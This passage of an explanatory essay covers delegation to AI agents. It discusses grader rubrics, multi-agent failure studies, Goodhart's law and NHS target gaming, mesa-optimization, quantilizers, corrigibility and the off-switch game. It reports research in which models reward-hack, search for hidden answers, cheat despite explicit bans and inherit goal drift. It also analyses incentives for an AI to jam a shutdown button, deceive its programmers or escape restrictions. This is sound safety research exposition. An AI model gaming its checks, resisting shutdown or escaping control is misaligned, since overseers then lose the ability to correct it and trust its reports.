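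In one example, an agent wrote a one-page report on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each one. The first draft covered five. It gave no figure for demand charges, and it cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company, where the rubric required EVgo's own annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The grader rejected the second draft because it cited a press release that EVgo had filed with the regulator instead of one of those reports. It accepted the third draft about 13 minutes after the start.

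The grader seems to have accepted an outdated figure, though. The rubric required the company's *most recent* annual or quarterly report, and the run took place in early May 2026, but the figure was the loss for 2024. Listed American companies normally have to file an annual report within about three months of the end of the year, so a newer one was almost certainly available. The grader can't see the writer's reasoning, but it runs on the same model and may overlook the same mistakes.

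Anthropic reports that rubrics with a separate grader raised success rates by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Although Anthropic was testing its own product, grading plausibly helps because it gives the agent feedback that a brief alone lacks. But a rubric can omit something that matters, and an agent may then satisfy the rubric without producing what the user wanted (reward hacking, discussed in the next section).

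### Matching the supervision to the task

A grader is useful only when someone can write down what to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that current systems delegate by simple rules of thumb and adapt badly to unexpected events. It lists eleven features of a task that a superior should consider. Verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity bear most directly on how to set a success criterion.

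*Verifiability* is how easily someone can check the result. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so the superior can give the work to an agent it doesn't trust. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or extensive oversight.

*Reversibility* is how far someone can undo an action's effects. An agent can rewrite a draft email but can't take back a sent one, so sending email calls for tighter limits on the agent's authority.

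*Subjectivity* is how much success depends on preference. Two agents can agree on whether a file opens, but a person who wants a striking logo usually has to see several before she can say what she means by "striking".

Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Event-triggered monitoring includes reporting by exception, as with Ashby's air-conditioned rooms. The features of a task suggest which kind to use:

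| Task | Easy to verify? | Reversible? | Matter of taste? | Suitable monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in a formal language | Yes | Yes | No | Event-triggered, when the proof passes or the budget runs out |
| Write a slogan | No | Yes | Yes | Periodic, with a few drafts each time |
| Survey a disputed field of research | No | Yes | Partly | Periodic, with spot checks of the sources |
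| Copy a database and delete the original | Yes | No | No | Continuous, with approval before the deletion |

Verifiability isn't enough, as the database example shows. A superior can easily check whether the copy is complete, but the result is useless if the superior checks only after the deletion.

Monitoring many subordinates closely is expensive. Management researchers call the number of people one manager can handle the *span of control*. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one person can oversee without getting tired or making too many mistakes. They expect the number to depend on the task, since critical work justifies closer oversight that costs more.

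### When every agent complies

Agents can also lose the purpose of an instruction as they pass it on. The management theorist Chester Barnard wrote in 1938 that people who accept an authority have a *zone of indifference*, a range of orders they carry out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI agents. Current models generally do what they are told unless a request violates their safety training or standing instructions. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding can therefore reach C without any agent questioning it.

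Suppose a user tells agent A, "I have a meeting in Chicago at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. Find me a cheap flight." A tells B to find the cheapest flight to Chicago on Tuesday. B tells C to book the lowest fare. C books a flight that lands at 9 p.m. and can't be refunded. C did what B asked and B did what A asked, so a check of either handoff would pass. The mistake would show up only if someone compared the booking with the user's original request, which C never saw.

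Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should notice when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then question it or ask a person. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". It works against two tendencies they describe. A subagent may be reluctant to challenge its superior because training has made it too agreeable, and a capable orchestrator may leave out things it wrongly assumes the subagent knows.

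Stopping to ask questions has drawbacks, however. If each of three agents in a chain stops to ask about one request in twenty, about one job in seven will stop at least once. Many of those questions would be pointless, and a person who answers pointless questions all day starts approving everything. The hard part is getting agents to ask at the right time.

An easier precaution is to pass the purpose down with the task. If A had added "so that the user can attend a meeting at 2 p.m.", and B had repeated it, C could have ruled out the evening flight on its own. For the same reason, the U.S. Army wants soldiers to know the intent of the commander two levels up.

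Dayan and Hinton, by contrast, used a second rule, *information hiding*, to deliberately keep a worker in their maze from knowing what task its manager had received. Their workers learned a separate value for each combination of location and order, so adding five possible orders from the next level up could make the worker's problem five times as large. They conceded that a worker who knew more could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. A language model can read one more sentence with very little extra computation, so this reason for hiding the purpose mostly no longer applies. Privacy can still be a reason, since a subagent that only compares fares doesn't need to know whom the user is meeting.

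### How often does delegation fail?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues studied records of agents working together on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Experts read about 150 records and identified 14 types of failure. Independent annotators agreed closely on how to apply these categories, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had a language model label more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

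A little over 40 percent of the failures came from system design, including poorly specified tasks and roles. About a third arose between agents, for example when one failed to ask for clarification or ignored what another had told it. The rest came from missing or mistaken checks. The most common single failure was repeating completed steps, at about one in six.

The researchers also tried to repair ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. On a small set of programming tasks, clearer roles raised its success rate from 25 to 34 percent. A new arrangement, in which the agents repeated the work until a senior agent confirmed that it had passed review, raised it to 41 percent. Better briefs and checks helped, but most of the tasks still failed. These systems ran on outdated models such as GPT-4o, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current ones would do.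 The types of failure will probably last longer, because an agent, however capable, can't coordinate with another agent that its brief doesn't mention.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of 180 combinations of model, task and structure, using three families of models and four sets of tasks. The structures were a single agent, agents that worked independently, agents that reported to an orchestrator, agents that talked among themselves, and a mixture of the last two.

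How much an orchestrator helped depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, central coordination improved performance by about 81 percent over a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent structure did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Coordination also helped little or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. That threshold is an average over the tasks in the study, and newer models will pass it on many more tasks.

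Kim and colleagues also estimated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before combining the results. These figures can't be simple ratios of failed tasks, because the single agents failed far more than 6 percent of the time, and 17.2 times that rate would exceed 100 percent. The figures are more useful as a ranking, which supports having a superior check the work before using it. They also suggest that an orchestrator lets many errors through.

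Errors can pass from one agent to the next even when nobody gives a bad order. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this in a simulated stock market, where an agent has to keep to its assigned investment goal despite pressure to pursue another. Recent models mostly kept to the goal when they started the task themselves, but many strayed when they took over from a weaker model that had already done so. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. How well a model followed higher-priority instructions in general did not reliably predict whether it would resist.

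These models still had the original goal in their context, so repeating it at each handover may not be enough. An orchestrator could give the next agent the goal and the current state of the work, without the record of what the previous agent did. This would remove the bad example, but also whatever the previous agent had learned about which approaches don't work.

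## What goes wrong when the criterion is not quite what was wanted?

The agent that booked a flight landing in Chicago at 9 p.m. did what its brief asked, and the user still missed a meeting at 2. At least three different failures can produce a result like this:

- The superior states the wrong criterion. The resident who forgot to tell her heating controller about the cat made this mistake.
- The subordinate meets the measure but not its purpose, as Volkswagen did when its software recognized the emissions test.
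- The subordinate acquires a different goal from the one its selection rewarded. A firm that promotes whoever sells the most may end up with managers who care about commissions and not about the firm.

A superior can often fix a misstated criterion by thinking harder or asking more questions. Gaming tends to get worse as the subordinate gets cleverer. A subordinate that has learned the wrong goal may keep it even when the criterion was right.

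### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a superior chooses among candidates, which might be job applicants, plans or programs, by a score that is roughly right:

score = true value + error

Suppose also that the true value and the error are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same variance. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected value of only 2, because on average half of a high score is luck. In general,

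expected value = score × P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the errors. The same fraction told the resident how much of a reported temperature error to correct.

The more candidates she chooses from, the more the winner falls short of its score. With both variances equal to 1, the averages are:

| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Shortfall |
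|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The true value also rises, so choosing from a thousand candidates is still better than choosing from ten. A superior who knows the variances can halve every score and avoid being disappointed.

Other kinds of error do more harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from a language model:

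| Output | How often the model produces it | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The score is a decent guide to the model's ordinary output because it ranks the good output above the mediocre one and the bad one rarely appears. Suppose the superior draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept output's average quality is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with four, because she usually avoids the mediocre output. It falls to 0.73 with 20 draws and 0.47 with 100, because a hundred draws nearly always include the bad output, which always scores highest.

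*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where further selection starts to do harm the *hacking threshold*. Not every measure has one. Depending on how the errors are distributed, harder selection may help throughout, harm from the start, or harm at first and help later. In the worked example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), optimizing one imperfect measure raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Optimizing another measure for the same task lowers the true reward immediately. A superior who can see only the score can't tell these cases apart, because the score goes up in all of them.

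The errors so far have been unintentional, but candidates may also fake their scores. In the bell-curve example, only about six honest candidates per thousand score between 3.5 and 4.5. If 20 of every thousand candidates can fake a score of about 4, whatever they are really worth, the average value of a candidate in that range drops from about 1.9 to 0.4. Halving the scores no longer corrects for this, because the right discount now depends on how many candidates are cheating. The problem gets worse if honest candidates see the fakers win and copy them.

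The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". He was thinking of the British government's attempts to control inflation through the money supply, but people now apply his observation, known as *Goodhart's law*, to almost any measure that becomes a target.

### The eight-minute ambulance

In 2001 the English Department of Health began publishing annual star ratings for trusts, the organizations that provide public health care. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results up to 2004. A trust's rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, a few of them "key". The paper described the system as "targets and terror" because managers of trusts that did badly risked public shame and the loss of their jobs.

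One key target was for ambulances to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40 percent. The target became part of the ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70 percent.

Other figures improved as well. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the countries without star ratings, the share of people on the list who had waited that long was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

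But the trusts supplied much of the data themselves, and nobody checked it systematically. The evidence of gaming came from several scattered sources:

- *The shape of the data.* If nobody interferes, the number of ambulance responses should fall off unevenly but gradually from one minute to the next. Some trusts instead had a spike at eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.
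- *Patients' accounts.* In 2004–05 the official figures had 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had.
- *Spot checks.* The Audit Commission visited 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors in 19. In three it found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists.
- *Records kept for another purpose.* One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

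Some trusts changed what they counted without falsifying anything. Trusts could start the clock for an ambulance at different moments, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of letting them in. Other hospitals put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds.

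A peak just below a limit doesn't prove cheating. Emergency departments also had a peak just before four hours, but staff could produce this honestly by hurrying to treat patients who had waited three and a half hours. The corrected ambulance records are much stronger evidence of cheating because inspectors found the actual changes.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real. Some of it probably was, since patients also reported shorter stays than two years earlier, when the patient survey gave a figure of 69 percent, though they never confirmed the official level. LSE quotes Nicholas Timmins's later judgement that there is "no doubt" the approach worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times. Both judgements can be right, because a target can improve what it measures while exaggerating the improvement and damaging something else.

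The ambulance target was also imperfect before anyone gamed it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions a classification of faulty measures into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, and the target arguably had all three. It was misweighted because it gave full credit for a response in 7:59 and none for one in 8:01. Its ontological error was using response time as a proxy for whether patients survived. Its scope error was leaving out urgent patients outside the top category, some of whom waited behind less serious cases.

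### A search can find something with a goal of its own

In these examples, the subordinate already exists when it receives the criterion, but developers of modern AI systems use a criterion to produce the subordinate. They choose a scoring rule, and a learning algorithm searches through possible neural networks by adjusting a network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise its score.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard argument that this leaves the network's own goal open. The network that the search finds may itself work by searching, for example by considering several plans and choosing the one that best fits an internal criterion. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, its internal criterion the *mesa-objective*, and the scoring rule used in training the *base objective*.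 The programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion did well in training.

Suppose programmers train an agent to get through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things then get the same score in every maze, so training doesn't favor either one. They behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

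The training mazes varied too little. The scoring rule was right, and the red-seeking agent satisfied it without gaming it, since it reached the door every time. The programmers could add blue doors, but only if they think of color, and the training doors may all share many other features.

In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the programmers delegate a criterion to the search, which applies it. They don't delegate it to the agent the search produces, and that agent need not contain the criterion at all. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the agent's goal to the training criterion *inner alignment*, and that of matching the training criterion to what people want *outer alignment*.

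"Risks from Learned Optimization" compares training to evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes but produced humans who sometimes decide not to have children. The paper offers this as an "evocative analogy" that wouldn't survive close scrutiny. It also stresses that many trained systems may not be optimizers at all. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so. We can't tell from a system's behavior alone whether it is searching internally, and in 2019 the paper's argument rested mostly on theory.

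### What the experiments have found

Researchers now have much more evidence about *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns its reward without doing the intended task. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave a range of coding models three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from large software projects. Gui cut off internet access and removed later versions of the software, which would have contained the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point, mostly on the hardest problems, looking first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the machine.

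Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut from training tasks that accidentally contained the answers. That is plausible, but the study didn't train any models, so it can't show where the habit came from. Gui also selected tasks that were hard enough to provoke hacking, so the result is a poor guide to how often models hack in ordinary work. Some of the behavior on Gui's list, such as querying installed packages, is also a normal step in fixing a bug in how a program finds its libraries, and one of the bugs was of this kind.

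METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident seemed driven mainly by working out how they were scored.

Training experiments test more directly whether the criterion determines what a model learns. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the experimenters told a model to hack its coding tests, collected its answers and discarded every answer that contained a hack. They then trained the model on the remaining honest answers, without the instruction to hack. After this training, the model hacked more than before. The experimenters think this happened because the reasoning before the honest answers was still preoccupied with the tests. They later counted that half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32 percent contained a stated intention to pass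 the tests. The experimenters had filtered only on the final answers, but the training also reinforced the reasoning that led to them.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model was trained entirely on examples of cheating, with an added instruction asking for the cheating. When the instruction was later removed, this model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. A plausible explanation is that when the instruction asks for cheating, the model can learn to follow instructions, whereas without it, the model learns from the examples that cheating is how to do the job.

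In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained this way exploited a loophole nearly every time during training but almost never after the instruction was removed. The method may be less effective in larger-scale reinforcement learning, where *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that found only partial protection. Anthropic has still reported using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

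These experiments are good evidence that a training criterion doesn't fully determine what a model learns. Models rewarded for the same answers can learn different habits, and a model trained on a correct criterion can still learn a bad habit. The experiments are much weaker evidence for mesa-optimizers, because none of them found a model searching internally for plans that serve some other objective. A habit that disappears when one sentence of instructions is removed also doesn't look much like a lasting goal.

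### More measures and surprise checks

A superior can compensate for an unreliable score by averaging several. If four scores have independent and equally large errors, an average of 4 implies an expected value of 3.2, rather than the 2 implied by a single score of 4. If all four share the same error, the average is no more accurate than any one of them.

Collecting several measures costs more, and the additional ones are often worse. Bevan and Hood distinguish "dials", which can be read directly, from "tin openers", which only show where to start asking questions. Waiting times are closer to dials, while a hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, because it may be high at a hospital that takes the sickest patients. They cite a model by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion. The star ratings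 used about 50 kinds of measure, and a trust with three stars could still have a scandalously poor clinical service.

For AI systems, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* proposes training against a set of plausible measures that all correlate well enough with the true reward, so that the system can't succeed by exploiting the quirks of just one. The drawback is caution, because a system that must do tolerably on every measure may have to pass up what would be best on the right one.

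Unannounced audits deter gaming by making it risky. If a trust gains 10 from a false record and loses 100 when auditors catch it, checking slightly more than one record in ten at random makes the expected loss larger than the gain. Auditors still need the time and authority to look, and they have to be able to recognize a false record. The superior also has to want to know about gaming, and Bevan and Hood suspected that the government preferred not to look closely because an audit might spoil its good news.

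They also recommend keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards, just as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. One of their examples is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical check of past deaths would have picked him out in 1988. But had he known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it, and the check would have cast suspicion on innocent doctors. Secrecy also leaves honest subordinates with less idea of what to aim for.

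Researchers use similar checks on AI models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) rewards a model for passing a leaky test and measures how many of those passes were genuine with a strict test that plays no part in training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any model that passes must have cheated. But rewarding a model for doing well on the strict test would make that test another target, so researchers have to keep their most accurate measure out of training, where it would otherwise be most useful.

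### Changing the criterion

A superior who discovers a loophole can close it. This works well when the criterion was merely misstated, as with the resident, who has to tell her controller about the cat only once.

Frequently revising targets gives subordinates who plan ahead a reason to hold back. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a factory that did very well could expect a harder target. According to the economist Alec Nove, a wise director fulfilled 105 percent of the plan but never 125. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect. A superior can avoid it by setting every subordinate the same fixed target, but then those already exceeding the target have no reason to keep doing so.

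A rule against gaming the criterion does not always prevent it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five AI models on puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with a hidden solution and a bug they could exploit. Some models cheated even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that a model first trained to have a better character still learned to hack when later training rewarded hacking.

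Developers can sometimes keep a faulty criterion and change what the model learns from it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method in which the model answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, but is trained on those answers as if the instructions had permitted it. This reduced several kinds of gaming, including writing code that only handled the test cases. Reversing the two sets of instructions strongly encourages misbehavior, according to *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, the researchers' own account, and did so in the experiment with perfect labels.

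### Asking for good enough

If optimizing a flawed measure too hard causes the damage, a superior can ask its subordinate to optimize less. The quantilizer formalizes this idea by picking at random among the better options. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which is a list of actions with a probability for each, such as the chance that a person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the measure and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose an ambulance trust's planning software has 100 plans that a human manager would be equally likely to propose. It scores them from 1 to 100 by the response times the trust would report under each plan. Plan 100, falsifying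 the records, does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do none.

| The software picks from | Average score | Chance of falsifying | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 plans | 50.5 | 1% | 10 |
| The top 50 | 75.5 | 2% | 20 |
| The top 10 | 95.5 | 10% | 100 |
| The best plan only | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

Going from the top ten plans to the single best one adds only 4.5 points to the score but multiplies the harm by ten. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. If the measure misses only harm and never good, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

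Taylor's quantilizer also addresses a general objection to asking only for "good enough". An agent that only has to reach some minimum might build another agent that maximizes, since that would certainly reach the minimum. A quantilizer would rarely build a maximizer if a person would rarely have built one.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers, which aim for a good enough score rather than the highest one, in three simple games. It compared them with maximizers of a flawed score and with plain imitation of human players. In a game about a car in a valley, the flawed score rewarded being far to the right, so the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games, but they did somewhat worse than imitation in two of them, and only the strictest quantilizer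 clearly beat imitation in the third.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If human managers falsify records one time in five, picking from the top tenth might mean falsifying every time. Repetition weakens the guarantee too. A trust that picks from its top ten plans once a month has an 88 percent chance of falsifying its records at least once in 20 months, compared with 18 percent if it picks from all 100. It also isn't clear how to build a quantilizer out of a modern AI system, and a recent discussion on Forethought's newsletter describes how to train one as an open problem.

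As Benson-Tilsen pointed out, moving the cut-off changes only how strongly a quantilizer optimizes, so falsifying the records remains the highest-ranked plan wherever the cut-off is set. To change that, the trust has to rank the plans by something other than the reported times they would produce.

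## What if the subordinate knows more or can do more than its superior?

The ambulance trust can change how its software ranks plans because its managers understand what they are changing and the software doesn't resist. A superior can't count on either condition when the subordinate is more capable than it is.

Benson-Tilsen uses "superiority" to refer to capability, such as how widely and forcefully something can act. Authority is separate and can come from a law, an office or the power to stop the subordinate. A judge can forbid an operation that she couldn't perform. A night watchman who can cut the power to a data center can stop its AI systems, even if he has no legal right to and doesn't know how they work. A court order works only on people who accept it or fear whoever enforces it, but a power switch works on any system that can't get to it first.

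### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they barely control. A subordinate who knows more than the superior can have real authority without formal authority. The superior could reverse the subordinate's decision, but will usually let it stand if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims don't differ too much.

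Suppose the owner of a drug company and her chief chemist each look for a project. The candidates look alike until someone investigates them, and some would be ruinous, so neither will pick one at random. The best project is worth B = 10 to the owner. The chemist prefers projects that would build his reputation, and his favorite is worth 8 to her on average. The ratio of these values, α = 0.8, measures how well his choice serves her. She finds her best project with probability E = 0.3, and he finds his with probability e = 0.6.

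| Who finds a project | Chance | If she keeps authority | If she hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.18 | Hers, worth 10 | His, worth 8 |
| Only the owner | 0.12 | Hers, worth 10 | Hers, worth 10 |
| Only the chemist | 0.42 | His, worth 8 | His, worth 8 |
| Neither | 0.28 | None | None |
| Average value to her | | 6.36 | 6.0 |

Keeping authority is worth EB + (1 − E)eαB to her, and handing it over is worth eαB + (1 − e)EB. The formulas differ only because of the first row, where both have found something and she would overrule him.

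Even if the superior keeps all the formal authority, the subordinate's choice prevails 42 percent of the time and hers 30 percent. When she has found nothing herself, her best option is to approve what he proposes, so he has the real authority.

Handing over formal authority also gives him more reason to search, because she can no longer overrule him. If his chance of finding a project rises to 0.8, handing over authority is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 7.0 to her, more than the 6.36 she gets by keeping it. A rise to just over 0.67 would be enough. These figures leave out the cost of searching and hold her effort fixed. In the model she would search less after handing over authority, but even if she stopped altogether she would get 6.4.

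A subordinate's skill also affects what he tells his superior. Suppose the chemist knows something that would make his superior's own search for a project easier. Telling her helps him if she then finds a project when he hasn't, but hurts him if she finds one and overrules his. Aghion and Tirole show that while she keeps authority, he gains by telling her only if the value to him of her favorite project, as a fraction of the value to him of his own, exceeds his chance of finding his own. If her project is worth half as much to him as his, he gains by telling her when he finds his own 40 percent of the time, but loses when he finds it 60 percent of the time. So a more capable subordinate may report less, just when his superior depends more on his reports.

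All this assumes that the subordinate's favorite project is good for the superior. Suppose its value to her is −5 instead of 8, and she can't tell. Approving whatever he proposes is then worth only 0.9 to her, or −0.5 if he becomes so skilled that he always finds his project. She would do better to reject everything she hasn't investigated herself, which is worth 3. Whether the subordinate's capability helps or hurts her depends on how close their aims are. If he can give her evidence that she can check immediately, she can refuse any proposal until he has ruled out the harmful projects.

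### Keeping the subordinate weaker

A superior that worries about a subordinate's abilities can try to limit them. Benson-Tilsen calls this *domination*, which means controlling something to make or keep it inferior. The superior might cut the subordinate off from some fields of activity, weaken it, or punish it for extending its control. He says the aim is to make the subordinate more predictable and less of a threat.

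Benson-Tilsen also thinks a subordinate is harder to steer the more ambitious it is, meaning the further it would push the world if nothing opposed it. A thermostat would gain nothing by escaping the resident's control, because it would never push the temperature past its setting. A subordinate with the goal of curing every disease would benefit from more money, more laboratories and fewer restrictions. Escape is then a *convergent instrumental goal*, a step that helps with almost any large aim. For the same reason, he considers a *satisficer*, which stops once it has enough, easier to dominate than an optimizer.

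One objection is that domination can provoke resistance. Suppose a subordinate gets 8 by obeying, 20 if it escapes, and nothing if it tries and fails. With a 35 percent chance of success, trying is worth 7, so it obeys. The superior then tightens the restrictions, which lowers the chance of escape to 25 percent but also lowers the value of obeying to 4. Trying is now worth 5, so the subordinate tries. A satisficer that was content with 8 could react the same way.

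Some restrictions can still work. If the superior could cut the chance of escape to 10 percent, the subordinate would obey again. But the superior has to know the chance and keep it low, which is difficult if the subordinate is better at finding ways out. The argument also applies only to subordinates that weigh whether to escape, and Benson-Tilsen notes that some don't.

Domination has drawbacks even when nobody resists. A ruler who fears a coup may divide his army into rival forces and keep replacing its commanders, which makes a coup harder but the army worse at fighting. Busseniers (2016) argues in *Is external control important for internal control?* that keeping others in a state they wouldn't stay in by themselves takes constant effort and can make the arrangement fragile. An agent can also control others without controlling its own situation. In one of Busseniers's examples, two agents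 each care about a different variable, and each holds the other's variable at a fixed value. Each therefore has complete control over the other but can't affect the variable it cares about.

### Corrigibility

A superior could try to make the subordinate willing to accept correction instead of making it weak. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with outside attempts to correct it. The agent must also not deceive its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them.

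They expected most capable agents not to be like this. An agent that maximizes some goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the agent off or gives it a different goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent both, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it another goal.

To study this in miniature, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The *shutdown problem* is to find a goal for it that meets five conditions:

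1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary task.

It is hard to set the right reward for an agent to shut down on command. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for finishing its task, there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the agent loses 1 point if it jams the button or tricks someone into pressing it. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent averages 7 by leaving the button alone and gets 9 by jamming it. If shutting down earns 20, the agent averages 15 by leaving the button alone and gets 19 by tricking someone into pressing it, which it might do by deliberately causing harm.

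At exactly 10, the agent has no reason to put effort into either. A method called *utility indifference* keeps the shutdown reward equal to whatever the agent would expect to get if nobody pressed the button. This meets the first condition, but two problems remain.

Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. It could make them stop safely when someone presses the button, but this would cause a slight delay. An indifferent agent won't accept any delay for this, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. So it fails the fourth condition.

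The second problem is that the agent can gain by causing its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the shutdown reward would rise to 10 and the agent would expect 10 either way. It therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third condition. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the reward might fix this, but they considered the fourth condition harder to meet.

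They also rejected simply penalizing deception, because an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers would have a reason to look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. They thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist but can't, since a system smarter than its makers might find a way.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent a reason to accept correction by making it uncertain about what its superior wants. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's only objective is to do what is good for the human, but only the human knows whether the action would be good for her.

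Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to the human and she never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains by keeping its off switch because it learns from her decision whether the action is good.

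Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with chance e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is better than 2 only if e is below 0.4.

That threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. If it thinks the action is good with chance p, and p is at least one half, it does better by deferring only when e is less than 1 − p:

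| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the human errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | Less than 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | Less than 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | Less than 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

A robot that is certain which action is best can't learn anything from the human's decision. If the human never errs, deferring gives the same result as acting, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse.

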